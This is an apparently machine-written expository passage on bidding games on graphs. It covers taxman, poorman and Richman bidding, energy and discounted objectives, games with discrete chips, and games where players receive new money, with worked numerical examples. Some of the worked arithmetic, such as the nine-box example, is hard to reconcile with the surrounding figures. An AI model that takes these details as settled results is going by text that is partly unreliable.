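Under taxman bidding, where a part τ of the bid goes to the bank, the value is also the average for a biased coin. If Blue's initial share is B, he wins each toss with probability (B + (1 − τ)(1 − B))/(2 − τ). For the advertising game this gives:

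| Blue's initial share | All to the opponent | Half to the bank | All to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/9 | 2/3 |

The richer player prefers poorman bidding and the poorer player prefers Richman bidding. With equal budgets, the two rules give the same value. On the row with three positions, if Blue has 2/3 of the total budget, the game is worth 12/7 to Blue under poorman bidding and 1 under Richman bidding.

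### Keeping the total above zero

In an energy game, Blue starts with some number of points and loses if his total falls to zero. Suppose he gains a point for each auction he wins and loses one for each auction Red wins. Under Richman bidding, Red can bring Blue's total to zero from any starting total, as long as Red has a positive budget. If coin tosses replace the auctions, the total also reaches zero with probability 1.

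Under poorman bidding, Blue can keep his total above zero if he starts with k points and more than (k + 2)/(2k + 2) of the money. He needs more than 3/4 with one point, 2/3 with two and 5/8 with three, and the share approaches 1/2 as k grows.

Avni and colleagues prove this formula by dividing the money into (k + 1)² equal parts and having Blue bid one of them. With two points, there are nine parts. Suppose Blue has slightly more than six and Red has the rest.

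- If Blue wins, he has slightly more than five of the remaining eight boxes, and 5/8 is the share he needs with three points.
- If Red wins, she pays at least one box, so Blue has more than six out of eight, and 3/4 is the share he needs with one point.

When Blue has one point and more than 3/4 of the money, he bids a quarter of the total. Red has less than that, so Blue wins the auction and never reaches zero points.

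### When early moves count for more

Another way to score an endless game is to count each reward for less than the one before. In June 2026, Asadi and colleagues became the first to study these discounted sums in bidding games. They use Richman bidding and ask what share Blue needs to guarantee a sum of at least s. They prove that this threshold equals 1 minus the probability that he can get at least s when coin tosses replace the auctions.

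For example, suppose Blue gets 1/2 for winning the first auction, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. If coin tosses replaced the auctions, his sum would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so he would get at least s with probability 1 − s. The threshold is therefore s, so with 60% of the money he can guarantee any sum below 0.6. Having more money helps here because half of the total depends on the first auction, but it doesn't help in the advertising game, where only the long-run average counts.

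### Averages with whole chips

In the advertising game, whole chips give the same value as divisible money. Suppose Red always bids zero and uses the tie-breaking marker whenever she has it. Blue can win an auction by paying Red a chip, but Red never pays any back, so he can do this only finitely many times. He can also win with the marker, but he gets it back only when Red uses it to win an auction. So in the long run he wins at most half the auctions, and he can secure half with the same strategy.

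In other closed regions, the payoff can depend on who has the chips, as in the earlier one-chip game, where Blue averages either 3/2 or 1/4. From the centre, Blue wants to move right and Red wants to move left. Blue gains 3 points from a trip to the right and back, and loses 2 from a trip to the left and back.

If Blue starts with the chip and the marker, he uses the marker to move right. Red uses it to move back, and they repeat this forever, so Blue gets three points every two moves. If Blue has only the marker, Red pays him the chip to move left, and he uses the marker to return. He then pays her the chip to move right, and she uses the marker to return. The players now hold what they started with, and Blue has gained one point in four moves.

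Avni and Sadhukhan solve these games by studying running totals. For each position and each holding of chips, they ask how many points Blue needs at the start to keep his total from ever falling below 0. For some holdings, no number is enough. The threshold is the smallest holding for which some number is enough, and it is also the smallest with which Blue can guarantee an average of at least 0.

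The necessary points are calculated for one move, two moves and so on. If the number ever exceeds the number of positions times the number of chips times the largest reward or loss on any move, it is treated as infinite. To take that many points from Blue, Red must bring the token back to an earlier position, with each player holding the same chips as before, after a loop in which Blue lost points. Red can then repeat the loop forever.

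At each position, Blue can ignore any chips above the threshold when he bids. This makes his strategy short to write down, but he may need more points at the start. In an example with five chips, Blue needs 2 points if he uses the extra chips and 5 if he ignores them, because ignoring them takes him around a point-losing loop two more times. With divisible money, by contrast, Blue's bids in the known strategies get smaller as his total rises.

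### When players receive new money

The rule that every closed region has a single winner also fails if players receive money during the game. *Bidding Games with Charging* studies games in which one or both players may receive a payment when the token arrives at a position. The players then rescale their budgets to total 1 again and bid as usual.

A player may now take a detour to collect money. In one example, Blue wants to reach b and can do so from position c, where he needs more than half the money. From position m, the token can move to c or to a bank. Each time the token arrives or stays at the bank, Blue receives twice the total money in the game.

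Blue can win from m with slightly more than 1/4 of the money. He bids 1/4. If Red outbids him and moves to c, Blue has more than 1/2 and wins the last auction. If Blue wins the bid, he moves to the bank with almost nothing, but the payment raises his share above 2/3. He then outbids Red three more times to stay there, which raises his share above 7/8. That is enough to win three auctions in a row and reach b. At m, he should go to the bank if he has half the money, but he can go straight to b if he has more than 3/4. His best move therefore depends on how much money he has, unlike in an ordinary Richman game.

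New money can also let Red keep the token away from b forever, even if b is the only target and the token can reach it from every position. In an example with a threshold of 3/8, Red moves the token back and forth between two positions. Suppose Blue has less than 3/8 when the token arrives at the first. The payment there leaves him with less than 1/2, so Red can bid 1/2 and move to the second position, where a payment raises her share to at least 6/7. She then bids 3/16, which is more than Blue has, and returns to the first position with more than 5/8. Without the payments, Blue would win with any positive budget.

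Thresholds still exist in these games, both for reaching a target and for visiting a position infinitely often. However, the equations for them may have more than one solution, so numbers that satisfy the equations need not be the thresholds. For Richman bidding with payments, finding the thresholds is known to be in coNP when Blue wants to reach a target and in NP when he wants to avoid one. Without payments, both problems are in NP and coNP.
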